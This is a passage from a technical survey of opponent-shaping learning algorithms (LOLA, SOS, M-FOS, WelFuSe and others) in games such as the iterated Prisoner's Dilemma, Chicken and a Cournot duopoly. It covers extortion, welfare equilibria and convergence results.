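The first row is the Nash equilibrium. The second row gives each firm a Stackelberg leader's belief and matches two original LOLA players with α = 1/2. Further corrections leave both firms worse off. In the limit, each firm believes that its rival will replace every unit it withholds, so neither expects to raise the price by cutting output. This is a borderline case of consistency, because each firm expects zero profit whatever it produces.

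Under COLA's equations, the same two firms reached the Nash equilibrium at α = 1/2. The outcomes differ because a COLA player must correctly predict the other's next learning step, which shrinks with α, while a firm in the economists' model must correctly predict the rival's whole reaction. So requiring "consistent beliefs" is not enough to determine how two leaders will fare.

Calderone and colleagues extend the analysis to quadratic games with many parameters, where the beliefs become matrices. They give conditions for a unique stable solution, but even quadratic games may have none. They also point to experiments in which people and adaptive machines repeatedly played a simple game and converged to equilibria of this kind, so the idea may describe some real learners.

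### Learning to shape other shapers

Shapers can also learn from playing each other, without an equation for what the opponent will do. M-FOS trains two separately initialised learners, first mostly against naive learners and then increasingly against each other. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) introduces DUOS, which learns the update rule itself. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two DUOS players both cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds overall, and in 99.8 per cent by the end. Players from different training runs followed similar paths, so the cooperation did not depend on playing an exact copy.

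The Prisoner's Dilemma is a fairly easy test, since two LOLA players also mostly learn to cooperate in it. A variant of DUOS trained only in self-play also reached mutual cooperation in Stag Hunt and in Chicken, where two Stackelberg leaders would crash. Both copies of that variant share one rule and train together from the start, so it is unclear how the variant would do against a shaper that had learned to insist on its own preferred outcome.

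## Which equilibrium a shaping learner reaches

The duopoly has only one Nash equilibrium, so a shaper can either stay there or move away. Many games have several, and then the more important question is which one the players reach. If shaping amounts to leading, a sole shaper should bring about the equilibrium it likes best, or an outcome it likes even more. Two shapers should each play their part in the outcome they prefer, which succeeds only if the two parts are compatible.

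They are compatible only in what Levi and colleagues call coincidental games, where the Stackelberg strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium.

These labels describe whether two leaders' plans are compatible, not whether the result is good. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is coincidental, because both leaders would commit to defecting and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Letcher's game has no Nash equilibrium, so it must be non-coincidental, yet two leaders in it do better than either expected.

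### How shapers arrive at tit-for-tat

Shapers tend to reach tit-for-tat among the many equilibria of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the 300-run comparison by Letcher and colleagues, SOS players learned it about as reliably as LOLA players, with an average loss close to 1, while players using the other four methods mostly defected. The runs used a discount factor of 0.96 and a look-ahead rate of 1, and the players started from random strategies that cooperated about half the time.

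Foerster and colleagues had earlier found much the same in 50 runs. Two LOLA players lost 1.06 per round on average with exact gradients and 1.17 when they estimated the gradients from play. Naive learners lost 1.98 in both cases. Foerster and colleagues also report that the players followed tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time with exact LOLA and 20.8 per cent with naive learning. The naive learners' figure may arise because always-defect agrees with tit-for-tat whenever the other player has just defected. It cannot mean that a fifth of the naive pairs cooperated, because their average loss would then have been about 1.8.

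Committing to tit-for-tat works because it makes the follower's future losses depend on what the follower does now. As before, p₁ and p₀ are the leader's probabilities of cooperating after the follower cooperates and after it defects. The follower gains from cooperating only if p₁ exceeds p₀ by at least about 0.52, so a commitment to cooperate unconditionally would not work, because it makes p₁ and p₀ equal.

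*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) describes how a shaper can find such a strategy from a random start. The shaper makes defection less valuable to the other player by defecting more often after it, and makes cooperation more valuable by cooperating more often after it. In LOLA's gradient, player 1's own term lowers both p₁ and p₀, because cooperating lowers its payoff and does not yet bring any benefit in return. The shaping term also lowers p₀, but it raises p₁. The two terms therefore conflict only over p₁, which rises only if the shaping term is strong enough to outweigh the other. This probably explains why all the methods Willi and colleagues tested led to defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03.

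LOQA is a shaping method that assumes the opponent favours actions with a higher estimated long-run value. It influences those values instead of differentiating through a learning step. It learned something close to tit-for-tat, but this commitment to retaliate weakened with further training, because the players were by then cooperating all the time and LOQA had no defections to learn from.

The result for SOS shows that a shaper can influence which equilibrium the players reach without moving the equilibria. SOS can stop only at the game's own fixed points, so its shaping has no lasting effect in the duopoly. But the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has many fixed points, and SOS affects which one the players reach by shaping strongly early in training, then less as they approach a fixed point.

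### Extortion

A sole leader can do better than tit-for-tat. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can enforce a linear relation between its score and its opponent's that favours the first player, which they call extortion. An opponent that adapts only to improve its own score then does best by cooperating.

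A leader can do better than tit-for-tat by changing it slightly. Suppose the leader cooperates with probability q in the first round and after each round in which the follower cooperates, and always defects after the follower defects. Tit-for-tat is the case q = 1. If q is above 0.52, the follower's best response is still to cooperate in every round, so the leader loses q per round on average and the follower loses 3 − 2q.

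| q | Leader's loss | Follower's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.94 |

The follower can't escape by cooperating less. If it cooperates in a share c of rounds over a long game, the leader cooperates in a share qc. Each time a player cooperates, its own payoff falls by 1 and the other player's rises by 2. Compared with mutual defection, the leader therefore gains (2 − q)c per round and the follower gains (2q − 1)c. With q = 0.8, the leader gains twice as much as the follower whatever c is, so the follower can lower the leader's payoff only by also lowering its own.

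Extortion is limited because the follower can always defect, which guarantees it a loss of no more than 2. The leader's loss therefore cannot fall below 0.5 against a best-responding follower. Near this limit, the leader's strategy is to defect nearly half the time while inducing the follower to always cooperate, so leadership alone does not imply mutual cooperation.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* tested this directly by pairing M-FOS with an opponent that is given M-FOS's next strategy and takes a thousand gradient steps towards its best response. This opponent is close to a Stackelberg follower. M-FOS reduced its average loss to 0.71, and the two players' payoffs had a nearly linear relation that favoured M-FOS, as under extortion.

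Levi and colleagues tested a method called SaSa against a naive learner. SaSa samples strategies for itself and, for each one, samples possible responses by the opponent. It then moves towards the strategy that would give it the highest reward if the opponent chose its own best sampled response. Unlike SaGa, SaSa accounts for how the opponent's response depends on its own choice, so it approximates a Stackelberg leader. Over 100 trials, SaSa's average reward was −0.730 and the naive learner's was −1.975. They take this as a sign that SaSa learned extortion on average.

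The two average losses also determine how often each player cooperated. If players 1 and 2 cooperate in shares c₁ and c₂ of rounds, their average losses are 2 + c₁ − 2c₂ and 2 + c₂ − 2c₁, which can be solved for c₁ and c₂. The table applies this calculation to three shapers playing against naive learners.

| Shaper | Shaper's loss | Naive learner's loss | Shaper cooperated | Naive learner cooperated |
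|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 1.28 | 1.54 | 55% | 63% |
| SaSa | 0.73 | 1.975 | 44% | 86% |
| M-FOS | 0.51 | 2.14 | 40% | 95% |

SaSa cooperated about half as often as its opponent, which fits a value of q near the limit of 0.52. M-FOS exploited its opponent more, making it lose more than 2 per round, which a best-responding follower would never accept. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and plain defection while the learner was still adjusting. It therefore profited from the learner's slowness as well as from leading. LOLA did better than its opponent, but its own loss stayed above 1, so it did not find extortion.

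### What happens when extortioners meet

Extortion does poorly against itself. If both players use the strategy above with q = 0.6, neither responds to a defection by cooperating, so cooperation soon stops. With a discount factor of 0.96, each loses about 1.94 per round. Either player would do better by switching to cooperation in every round, so this pair of strategies is not a Nash equilibrium.

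The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore non-coincidental if players can set the usual five probabilities freely. Levi and colleagues list a version of it among their coincidental games, but in that version a strategy is a single number that sets the mixture of always-defect and tit-for-tat. A follower limited to this range cannot keep cooperating after the leader defects, so extortion only provokes retaliation, and both leaders choose tit-for-tat. Whether a game is coincidental can thus depend on which strategies the players can express.

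*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) makes a related objection to Press and Dyson. It argues that zero-determinant strategies, the wider family that includes extortion, are unstable in an evolving population, where successful strategies spread and increasingly meet copies of themselves. Players who could recognise their own kind would have an advantage, but only until their opponents evolved ways to defeat the recognition.

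Strong shapers can nevertheless learn to cooperate with each other. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), training M-FOS against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training two M-FOS players to shape each other produces reciprocity. Two M-FOS players trained together lost 1.01 per round and mostly ended up playing tit-for-tat. The equilibrium a shaper reaches therefore depends on the population it learns in as well as its ability to lead.

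The search method can also affect which equilibrium a learner reaches. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, with a loss of 0.73 compared with LOLA's 2.09. When M-FOS was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning instead, both players lost about 1. The genetic algorithm result is consistent with Foerster and colleagues' earlier expectation that a global search might exploit LOLA.

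### Stag Hunt

The remaining games are simpler, and the leader's preferred outcome is easy to see from their payoffs. Levi and colleagues use the following payoffs, with player 1's listed first. Higher numbers are better.

| Game | Both choose the first action | Only player 2 chooses the second | Only player 1 chooses the second | Both choose the second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (stag, hare) | 10, 10 | 1, 8 | 8, 1 | 5, 5 |
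| Chicken (swerve, straight) | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In Stag Hunt, two leaders both hunt stag and each gets 10, so even leaders who misjudge each other should do well.

Shapers that follow gradients do not always reach the better equilibrium. Suppose the leader hunts stag with probability p, and the follower joins in only if p is above 2/3. The leader's average payoff is 5 − 4p below that value and 8 + 2p above it. The best commitment is p = 1, but a leader that starts at p = 0.3 improves its payoff by lowering p, and ends up hunting hare for a payoff of 5. Even if it perfectly predicts the follower's response to each choice, it can miss the better equilibrium because raising p lowers its payoff until p passes 2/3.

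In experiments by Levi and colleagues, naive learners and exact LOLA players reached the hare equilibrium from large regions of starting points. SaSa players consistently reached the stag equilibrium, since sampling lets them compare strategies that are far apart.

### Conflicting results in Chicken

In Chicken, a sole leader gets 1 and its follower −1, while two leaders crash and get −100 each. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports results close to both predictions. LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner, which averaged −0.97, while two LOLA players averaged −85.96 each.

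The outcome also depended on who committed first, and the player already committed when the other began to adapt had the advantage. LOLA usually started going straight after a single update, so an M-FOS player with a random starting strategy had to give way, and averaged −0.94 while LOLA averaged 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its starting strategy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

The evidence on self-play is less consistent. Willi and colleagues found that players using Taylor LOLA or SOS crashed, but players using exact LOLA swerved at a high look-ahead rate. Players using COLA, higher-order LOLA or competitive gradient descent also swerved. Levi and colleagues used the same payoffs but found that players using exact LOLA crashed.

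Willi and colleagues' high look-ahead rate was 0.5, and their step size was also 0.5. Levi and colleagues used a look-ahead rate of 25 and a step size of 0.1. Neither experiment varied one setting while holding the other fixed, so we can't tell which setting made the difference.

A calculation suggests that the look-ahead rate, α, affects the outcome. Suppose each player controls the log-odds of swerving, as in Willi and colleagues' experiment, and starts with a swerving probability of one half. With α = 25, each exact LOLA player forecasts that the opponent's log-odds will rise by about 306 in one step, which makes swerving practically certain. Going straight is the better reply if the opponent swerves more than 99 per cent of the time. If the players' strategies stay equal, each forecasts a swerving probability above 99 per cent until both actually swerve only about 0.4 per cent of the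 time, when a crash is nearly certain. With α = 0.5, the forecast drops below 99 per cent earlier, when both swerve about 19 per cent of the time.

This makes the crash at α = 25 unsurprising, but it doesn't prove that players with α = 0.5 will swerve, because their shaping terms still push them towards going straight even after the forecast has changed. The LOLA players in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* also used the exact formula and crashed, so Willi and colleagues' result is the exception among the three.

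The disagreement matters for Levi and colleagues, who cite Willi and colleagues' experiment to support their claim that shapers fail in Chicken because they approximate Stackelberg leaders. Exact LOLA avoided the crash in that experiment, even though it follows more directly from Levi and colleagues' derivation than Taylor LOLA does. SOS is also a difficult case for their theory. They first derive it as an approximation of a Stackelberg strategy, then exclude it from their account of the crash because it corrects for arrogance, yet SOS players crashed in the same experiment.

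Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium of the single-round game, because either player could gain 1 by going straight. The players who swerved therefore did not reach the equilibrium that either would choose as leader.

### Bach or Stravinsky and the Ultimatum game

Bach or Stravinsky resembles the earlier restaurant example, with concerts in place of meals. A sole leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1, but if both insist on their favourites, they go to different concerts and get nothing. As in Chicken, two leaders do worse than if either had given way, but they lose much less than they would in Chicken.

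Which player leads can also matter, as in the Ultimatum game. Player 1 proposes to split $10 either equally or with $8 for itself and $2 for player 2. Player 2 always accepts an equal split but may reject an unequal one, leaving both with nothing.

If player 1 leads, it proposes the unequal split, and player 2 accepts because $2 is better than nothing. If player 2 leads, it commits to rejecting unequal offers, so player 1 proposes the equal split. Committing to accept unequal offers less than five-eighths of the time also works, because player 1 then expects less than $5 from making one. If both lead, player 1 makes the unequal offer, player 2 rejects it, and neither gets anything.

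Willi and colleagues found that at low look-ahead rates every method they tried led to the unequal split. At high rates, only COLA players consistently reached the equal split, while players using LOLA, SOS or competitive gradient descent did not. This only loosely fits the interpretation of a shaping learner as a Stackelberg leader. Player 2 would obtain an equal split as leader, but both COLA players shape each other, and nothing in the method makes player 2 the leader. COLA players agree on how each will respond to the other, and here that happens to produce the outcome player 2 prefers.

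A follower facing extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is in a position much like player 2's. It does better by cooperating than by defecting, so if it only adapts, it will accept a small share of the gains. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* suggests that the follower could escape by recognising that the extortioner can also change its strategy, and punishing the extortioner until it does. This would require the follower to act as a leader.

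### Welfare equilibria

Levi and colleagues propose that leaders keep predicting the other player's best response but stop choosing solely for their own benefit. Let w(x, y) be a welfare function, which scores an outcome for both players. Player 1 then chooses x to

maximise w(x, r(x)),

where r(x) is still player 2's selfish best response. Player 2 chooses y in the same way. Levi and colleagues call the resulting pair of strategies a welfare equilibrium. They consider three welfare functions, where R1 and R2 are the players' rewards:

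- The greedy function is the player's own reward, R1 for player 1 and R2 for player 2.
- The egalitarian function is the smaller of R1 and R2.
- The fairness function is −|R1 − R2|.

The greedy function gives an ordinary Stackelberg strategy. The others can prevent the conflicts between leaders.

| Game | One player leads | Both lead greedily | Both use another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1, −1 if player 1 leads | −100, −100 | about −0.01 each, egalitarian |
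| Bach or Stravinsky | 2, 1 if player 1 leads | 0, 0 | 0.67 each, fairness |
| Ultimatum | 8, 2 if player 1 leads; 5, 5 if player 2 leads | 0, 0 | 5, 5, egalitarian |

In Chicken, two egalitarian players each swerve about 99 per cent of the time, which is the game's mixed-strategy equilibrium. They crash about once in 10,000 games.

The egalitarian function doesn't help in Bach or Stravinsky, because the smaller payoff is 1 at both concerts and the players have no consistent way to choose one. Under the fairness function, each player goes to its own favourite concert two-thirds of the time. The result is fair, but each player averages only 0.67, less than the 1 it would get by joining the other player at its favourite. Players who could take turns would each average 1.5.

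No single function works in every game. Levi and colleagues construct the Eagle game, which has these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 4, 1 | −4, −1 |
| Player 1 defects | −2, −3 | 2, 3 |

Two greedy leaders get −4 and −1, and two players who value fairness each get 0. Two egalitarian players get 2 and 3, because they choose the equilibrium where the worse-off player does best.

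### When a selfish player should stop being greedy

A selfish player has no reason to maximise anything except its own reward against an opponent that always best-responds, because the greedy choice is then best by definition. In the tandem game, where two cyclists pedal in opposite directions, a selfish player does have a reason to maximise something else if the other player also leads. The table gives the players' rewards for each pair of welfare functions they can choose, with forces limited to between −2 and 3.

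| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is egalitarian or fair |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is greedy | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| Player 1 is egalitarian or fair | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 |

Being greedy is strictly dominated, meaning it is worse for player 1 whatever player 2 chooses. If player 2 is greedy, player 1 gets −30 by being greedy and −11.24 by being egalitarian. If player 2 isn't greedy, those payoffs are −6.24 and 0. The same is true for player 2, so neither player has to be altruistic to give up greed.

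This result does not depend on the upper limit being 3. Suppose the upper limit is M, for any M above 1/2, and the lower limit is 1 − M, so that a follower can always compensate. A greedy leader pushes with force M, and an egalitarian one with force 1/2. A player who switches from greedy to egalitarian gains (M − 1/2)² if the other is egalitarian and 3(M − 1/2)² if the other is greedy. Both gains grow as M rises.

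A player usually does not know in advance whether its opponent will follow or lead. Levi and colleagues designed Welfare Function Search, or WelFuSe, to find out by trial and error. It works with any shaping algorithm that can maximise a chosen welfare function:

1. It starts a batch of learning runs and randomly assigns a welfare function to each.
2. In each run, the shaper maximises its assigned function on the assumption that the opponent maximises its own reward.
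3. At the end, it records the player's own reward from each run and resets everyone's strategies.
4. For each run in the next batch, it draws one past result at random for each welfare function and uses the function with the best result.

The repeated draws make successful welfare functions more common without immediately eliminating the others. A WelFuSe player is selfish about which function it adopts, because the final criterion is always its own reward.

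Levi and colleagues tested WelFuSe with exact LOLA in Chicken, in batches of 100 runs of 1,000 learning steps each. Against naive learners, it quickly settled on the greedy function and earned as much as ordinary exact LOLA. In self-play, it selected a mixture of the other two functions instead, and the players avoided the crash.

### Objections to the search for a welfare function

The search can only choose from a fixed set of functions. In Chicken, the set has three functions, including one that suits naive opponents and two that work in self-play. The set might not include a suitable function for another game, and the Eagle game shows that a reasonable-looking function can lead to a poor outcome. Adding more functions would give the search more options but require more trials.

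Another objection is that the egalitarian and fairness functions compare the two players' rewards directly, so they depend on how each player's rewards are scaled or shifted. Suppose we add 10 to all of player 2's payoffs in Chicken. This doesn't change either player's best responses, so the equilibria stay the same. But player 1 is now always worse off than player 2, so both egalitarian players maximise player 1's payoff. Player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, which is the outcome player 1 would have chosen as a greedy leader.

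A player could exploit this by understating its own payoffs. If player 1 convinces player 2 that all of player 1's payoffs are 10 lower than they are, player 1 gets the same advantage. Followers can already gain by misreporting their payoffs to an ordinary leader, and a welfare function gives them another way to do so.

Levi and colleagues acknowledge the problem of scale and suggest a correction. They measure each player's reward relative to what it would get as a sole leader, then divide by the size of its arrogance penalty, the shortfall when both players lead. In Chicken, the sole leader's reward is 1 and the penalty is 101 for both players. With this correction, adding a constant to one player's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number has no effect. But the players must first work out both leaders' strategies and the best responses to them, which is often the hard part of the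 original problem. The division also fails if the arrogance penalty is zero, so Levi and colleagues propose the correction only for non-coincidental games.

The search also needs repeated episodes in which both players can start again. This is reasonable for a designer who trains players in a simulator, but an independent opponent may not reset what it has learned. Early trials can also go badly. In Chicken, the players crash when both are greedy, which happens in about one pair in nine when two WelFuSe players begin with three equally likely functions.

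Levi and colleagues tested WelFuSe in Chicken only against naive learners and itself. An opponent that always goes straight would be a harder test. The best reply is to swerve, so a search that selects functions by their payoff would tend to favour those that make the player swerve. WelFuSe may then avoid the crash by becoming a follower, and an opponent that anticipated this would have good reason to keep going straight.

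## Whether shaping learners settle

A learner reaches an equilibrium only if play comes to rest. "Convergence" can mean that the players stop moving, that they stop at a fixed point of the original game, or that they stop somewhere good. The games already discussed show that these can come apart:

| | Do the players settle? | At a fixed point of the game? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learners, L1 = xy, L2 = −xy | no | – | they spiral outwards |
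| Naive learners, repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | yes | yes | mutual defection |
| One LOLA player (α = 1/2) and a naive learner, duopoly | yes | no | the shaper earns a leader's profit |
| Two exact LOLA players (α = 1/2), duopoly | yes | no | both earn nothing |

A leader needs play to settle, because a follower can best-respond only to a choice that stays roughly constant. The leader also cares how low its loss is where play settles, but it has no reason to care whether the simultaneous gradient ξ is zero there. An algorithm that stops only at fixed points, where ξ is zero, cannot stop at the duopoly's Stackelberg equilibrium.

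Most of the theory is nevertheless about fixed points, partly because they are easier to analyse.

### Why LookAhead converges near a stable fixed point

Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges to any stable fixed point from nearby, provided α is small enough. In their version α is both the look-ahead rate and the step size, so one round of learning takes θ = (x, y) to

θ − α(I − αJ°)ξ,

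where J° is the game Jacobian J with its diagonal blocks set to zero.

The proof uses Ostrowski's theorem, a standard result about repeated updates. If every eigenvalue of the update's Jacobian at a fixed point has absolute value below 1, the update converges to that point from all nearby starting points, and the distance to it shrinks at least geometrically.

Since ξ is zero at a fixed point, the matrix for LookAhead is I − α(I − αJ°)J. The step-size limit is the same as for naive learning, with the corrected Jacobian (I − αJ°)J in place of J, so α must be below 2m/(m² + n²) for each eigenvalue m + ni of this matrix. The main task is therefore to show that these eigenvalues all have positive real parts.

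Let D be the diagonal blocks of J, so that J° = J − D. Then

(I − αJ°)J = (I + αD)J − αJ².

A change of coordinates by M, the square root of I + αD, turns the first part into MJM without changing its eigenvalues. At a stable fixed point, J is positive semidefinite, so MJM is too, and the first part never pushes the players away from that point. The second part is close to −αJ² when α is small.

Now take any direction u. If uᵀJu is positive, the first part already pulls the players inwards, and a small enough α cannot undo this. If uᵀJu is zero, the symmetric part of J contributes nothing in that direction, so Ju = Au, where A is the antisymmetric part. The second part then gives

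−α uᵀJ²u = α|Au|²,

which is positive because J is invertible. LookAhead therefore adds an inward pull in exactly those directions where naive learners would only turn.

### What "local" and "small step" leave out

The theorem doesn't specify how close the players must start or how small α must be. Both depend on derivatives at a point the players haven't found yet.

A small α is not automatically safe if the look-ahead rate and the step size can differ. In the game L1 = xy, L2 = −xy, the corrected Jacobian has eigenvalues α ± i, so a step size η works only if

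η < 2α/(1 + α²).

Players with a look-ahead rate of 0.04 and a step size of 0.1 still spiral outwards. To avoid this, the step size has to be less than about twice the look-ahead rate, so players who look ahead less also need smaller steps.

The theorem also assumes exact gradients and an invertible J. Letcher and colleagues argue that they have to assume invertibility because, even with a single loss, a point with a singular second derivative can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.

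Ostrowski's theorem applies wherever an update comes to rest, including at a leader's resting point that is not a fixed point of the game. For an original LOLA player and a naive follower in the duopoly, the matrix of derivatives has determinant 3 − 2α and trace 4 − α. Both eigenvalues therefore have positive real parts for any α below 3/2, which is why the players converge in that range. A leader has no guarantee of convergence that covers every game, because the definition of a stable fixed point does not constrain the derivatives at a leader's resting point.

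### Stable Opponent Shaping, line by line

SOS tries to keep LookAhead's guarantee and LOLA's influence over the opponent. Write ξ₀ for LookAhead's gradient, (I − αJ°)ξ, and χ for the vector with entries D2L1·D21L2 and D1L2·D12L1. The Taylor version of LOLA follows ξ₀ − αχ. SOS follows

ξ₀ − pαχ,

where the weight p lies between 0 (LookAhead) and 1 (LOLA). In every round it chooses p afresh, using two constants a and b between 0 and 1:

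1. Compute ξ₀ and χ at the current point.
2. If −αχ and ξ₀ have a positive inner product, set p₁ = 1. If the inner product is negative, set p₁ to a|ξ₀|² divided by its size, or to 1 if that is smaller.
3. If |ξ| is below b, set p₂ = |ξ|². Otherwise set p₂ = 1.
4. Let p be the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and take a step of size α against ξ₀ − pαχ.

The second line keeps the inner product of the final gradient with ξ₀ at or above (1 − a)|ξ₀|², so the shaping term can slow LookAhead down but never cancel it. The third line switches shaping off near fixed points.

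The tandem game, L1 = (x + y)² − 2x and L2 = (x + y)² − 2y, shows both at work. With α = 0.1, two LOLA players stop where x + y = 4/3, because each player's entry of ξ₀ is 0.53 and the shaping term is −0.53, so they cancel. At that point, SOS with a = b = 0.5 sets p to 0.5, which leaves each player a gradient of 0.27, so x and y both decrease. When x + y has fallen to 1.1, the second line would allow p = 0.18, but the third limits it to 0.08.

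In 300 runs with these settings, SOS players always returned to the line x + y = 1, even when they started from LOLA's resting points. The local convergence theorem doesn't explain this result, because J is singular everywhere in the tandem game.

Letcher and colleagues prove three results for SOS, all for small enough α and any choice of a and b:

- SOS converges to a stable fixed point if the players start near enough to it.
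- If SOS converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the game.
- Players who start at random near a strict saddle almost never converge to it.

The first result follows from LookAhead's. Close to a fixed point, p equals |ξ|², which is zero at the point, as are its derivatives, so SOS has the same corrected Jacobian there as LookAhead. The square matters because if p were |ξ|, the shaping term would shrink only as fast as ξ₀ and could remain comparable to it in size. The second result depends on the limit in line 2 and applies only if SOS converges, which it might not.

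None of the three results distinguishes good fixed points from bad ones. Shaping fades near any fixed point, even one that is bad for every player. Letcher and colleagues therefore set b to only 0.1 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, to keep shaping on until the players were very close to a fixed point.

"Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games" also tests the methods by training generative adversarial networks to reproduce several clusters of data. LookAhead eventually covered all the clusters, but slowly. LOLA covered them quickly, then often drifted away from the right distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, while SOS did not.

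### Giving up the lead

An SOS player behaves like a leader while the players' strategies are still changing and like a LookAhead player once they settle. It loses nothing by this switch if the outcome it wants as leader is itself a fixed point, as mutual tit-for-tat is in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Under SOS, player 1 loses the whole gain from leading in the duopoly, earning 16 instead of 18. SOS cannot sustain extortion either. Against a follower that cooperates in every round, an extortioner could lower its loss by defecting more often, so the pair of strategies is not a fixed point.

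SOS looks better when both players shape. Two SOS firms that settle each earn 16, while two exact LOLA firms with α = 1/2 earn nothing. A firm that uses SOS therefore earns 2 less against a follower but 16 more against another shaper. That trade is worthwhile for a designer who controls both players, but not for a single firm that knows its rival is a naive learner.

SOS also suits a single designer because all the players share one p, which depends on everyone's gradients. An independent player could not compute it from its own loss.

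### The Impossible Market

LookAhead and SOS have only local guarantees, and Letcher shows that this isn't just a gap in the proofs. He considers any learning rule, deterministic or random, that computes the next point from earlier ones, and calls it reasonable if it meets two conditions:

- It stops only where ξ = 0.
- With suitable settings, it almost never converges to a strict maximum, a fixed point where J is negative definite.

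A rule is global if, with suitable settings, it stays bounded and converges from every starting point in every well-behaved game. A game is well-behaved if both losses are analytic (equal to their power series near every point) and grow without bound in every direction, and if J is invertible at every fixed point. Gradient descent on a single loss is global.

No reasonable rule is global once there are two players. The counterexample is Letcher's game from earlier sections, which Levi and colleagues call the Impossible Market:

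L1 = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g and L2 = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g,

where g = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)].

The sixth powers make both losses grow in every direction. The terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 give each player's loss a maximum at the origin in that player's own parameter, and the terms xy and −xy give the players opposite incentives around it. Letcher proves that ξ is zero only at this maximum, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

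Any learning rule in this game must therefore diverge to infinite losses, converge to the maximum, stop at a point where ξ is not zero, or move around forever. Letcher ran naive learning, consensus optimization, SGA, competitive gradient descent, LookAhead, LOLA, SOS and three other methods with a step size of 0.01. All ten cycled in every one of 1,000 runs.

Other settings can produce other failures. Consensus optimization, for example, settles at the maximum if λ is above 1/2 and the steps are small.

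Reasonable learning rules can fail to find a good fixed point even when the game has one. Letcher changes the game in a tiny disc around the origin so that the origin becomes a strict minimum and remains the only fixed point. LookAhead's local theorem now applies there, but he can make the probability that a reasonable rule ever finds the minimum arbitrarily low by shrinking the disc.

One might also hope for better behaviour in zero-sum games. Letcher proves that all ten methods almost surely stay bounded without converging, for small enough settings, in the zero-sum game

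L1 = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4, L2 = −L1.

These rules therefore have no measure of progress in either game. A measure of progress here is a continuous function, bounded below, that falls with every step until the players stop.

Both of Letcher's conditions for a resting point are based on what a player could gain if the other kept its strategy fixed. This test suits a naive learner but not a leader. A Stackelberg leader in the duopoly fails the first condition because it stops at (6, 3) with a nonzero gradient, and a leader in the Impossible Market fails the second.

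### Committing to zero

Each player's Stackelberg strategy in the Impossible Market is 0. If player 1 commits to x = 0, player 2's loss is y⁶/6 − y²/2 − y⁴/4, which is lowest at y = ±1.27. Player 1's loss is y⁴/4, or 0.654 at either point.

Player 2 prefers the positive value of y when x is slightly positive and the negative value when x is slightly negative. In both cases the term xy adds about 1.27|x| to player 1's loss. The loss L1(x, r(x)) therefore has a corner at x = 0, and player 1 does worse by moving either way.

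The leader's gradient does not help at this corner, because player 2's best response jumps from one side to the other. A calculation suggests that a leader using this gradient with a fast follower would cycle too. Starting with y near 1.27, player 1 lowers x past zero and continues to lower it, because player 2 stays at a minimum that is now only local. Eventually that minimum disappears, player 2 jumps to a negative y, and player 1 starts raising x.

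SaGa samples possible replies and assumes the opponent will choose its best one. Levi and colleagues show that two SaGa players consistently reach (0, 0) here, whereas naive learners and exact LOLA players cycle. An exact LOLA player predicts one small step from the current y. A SaGa player's samples can include values of y with the opposite sign, so as soon as x becomes negative, the player predicts a negative y and turns back.

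This doesn't contradict Letcher's theorem, which covers random learning rules such as SaGa and allows convergence to the strict maximum as one of four outcomes. SaGa settles by violating the condition that a reasonable rule must avoid such points. But with a fixed step size η, the players only hover near the origin, because the gradient just beside it is about 1.27 and each step can overshoot by up to 1.27η.

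Whether (0, 0) is worth reaching is less clear. Levi and colleagues defend committing to 0 by comparing it with the worst moments of the cycles, but the worst moments are not the average. The players' total loss is

[x²(x⁴ − 3) + y²(y⁴ − 3)]/6,

which is negative whenever x and y both lie between −1.32 and 1.32 and are not both zero. Naive learners with small steps end up inside this square and stay there. The game looks the same if the players swap roles and (x, y) becomes (y, −x), so over a cycle both have the same average loss, and it is below zero. On average, then, both players do better by cycling than by both committing to 0. Commitment suits a player who mainly wants to avoid bad moments, or who needs a stable result.

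### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent convergence proofs avoid Letcher's obstacle by excluding games like his. The simplest restriction is to monotone games, where J is positive semidefinite everywhere, as in the duopoly, the tandem game and the game xy. *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (2026) proves convergence in these games for Lookahead, an optimiser that takes several ordinary gradient steps, then averages the result with its starting point. Despite its name, Lookahead does not anticipate an opponent, and it needs no second derivatives.

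A weaker restriction allows losses with more complicated shapes. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, require that

|D1L1|² ≥ 2μ[L1(x, y) − minimum of L1 over x],

and the same for every other player, with μ > 0. A player whose own gradient is zero must then already be playing a best response, so every fixed point is a Nash equilibrium. They also assume that at least one Nash equilibrium exists. The Impossible Market fails both requirements.

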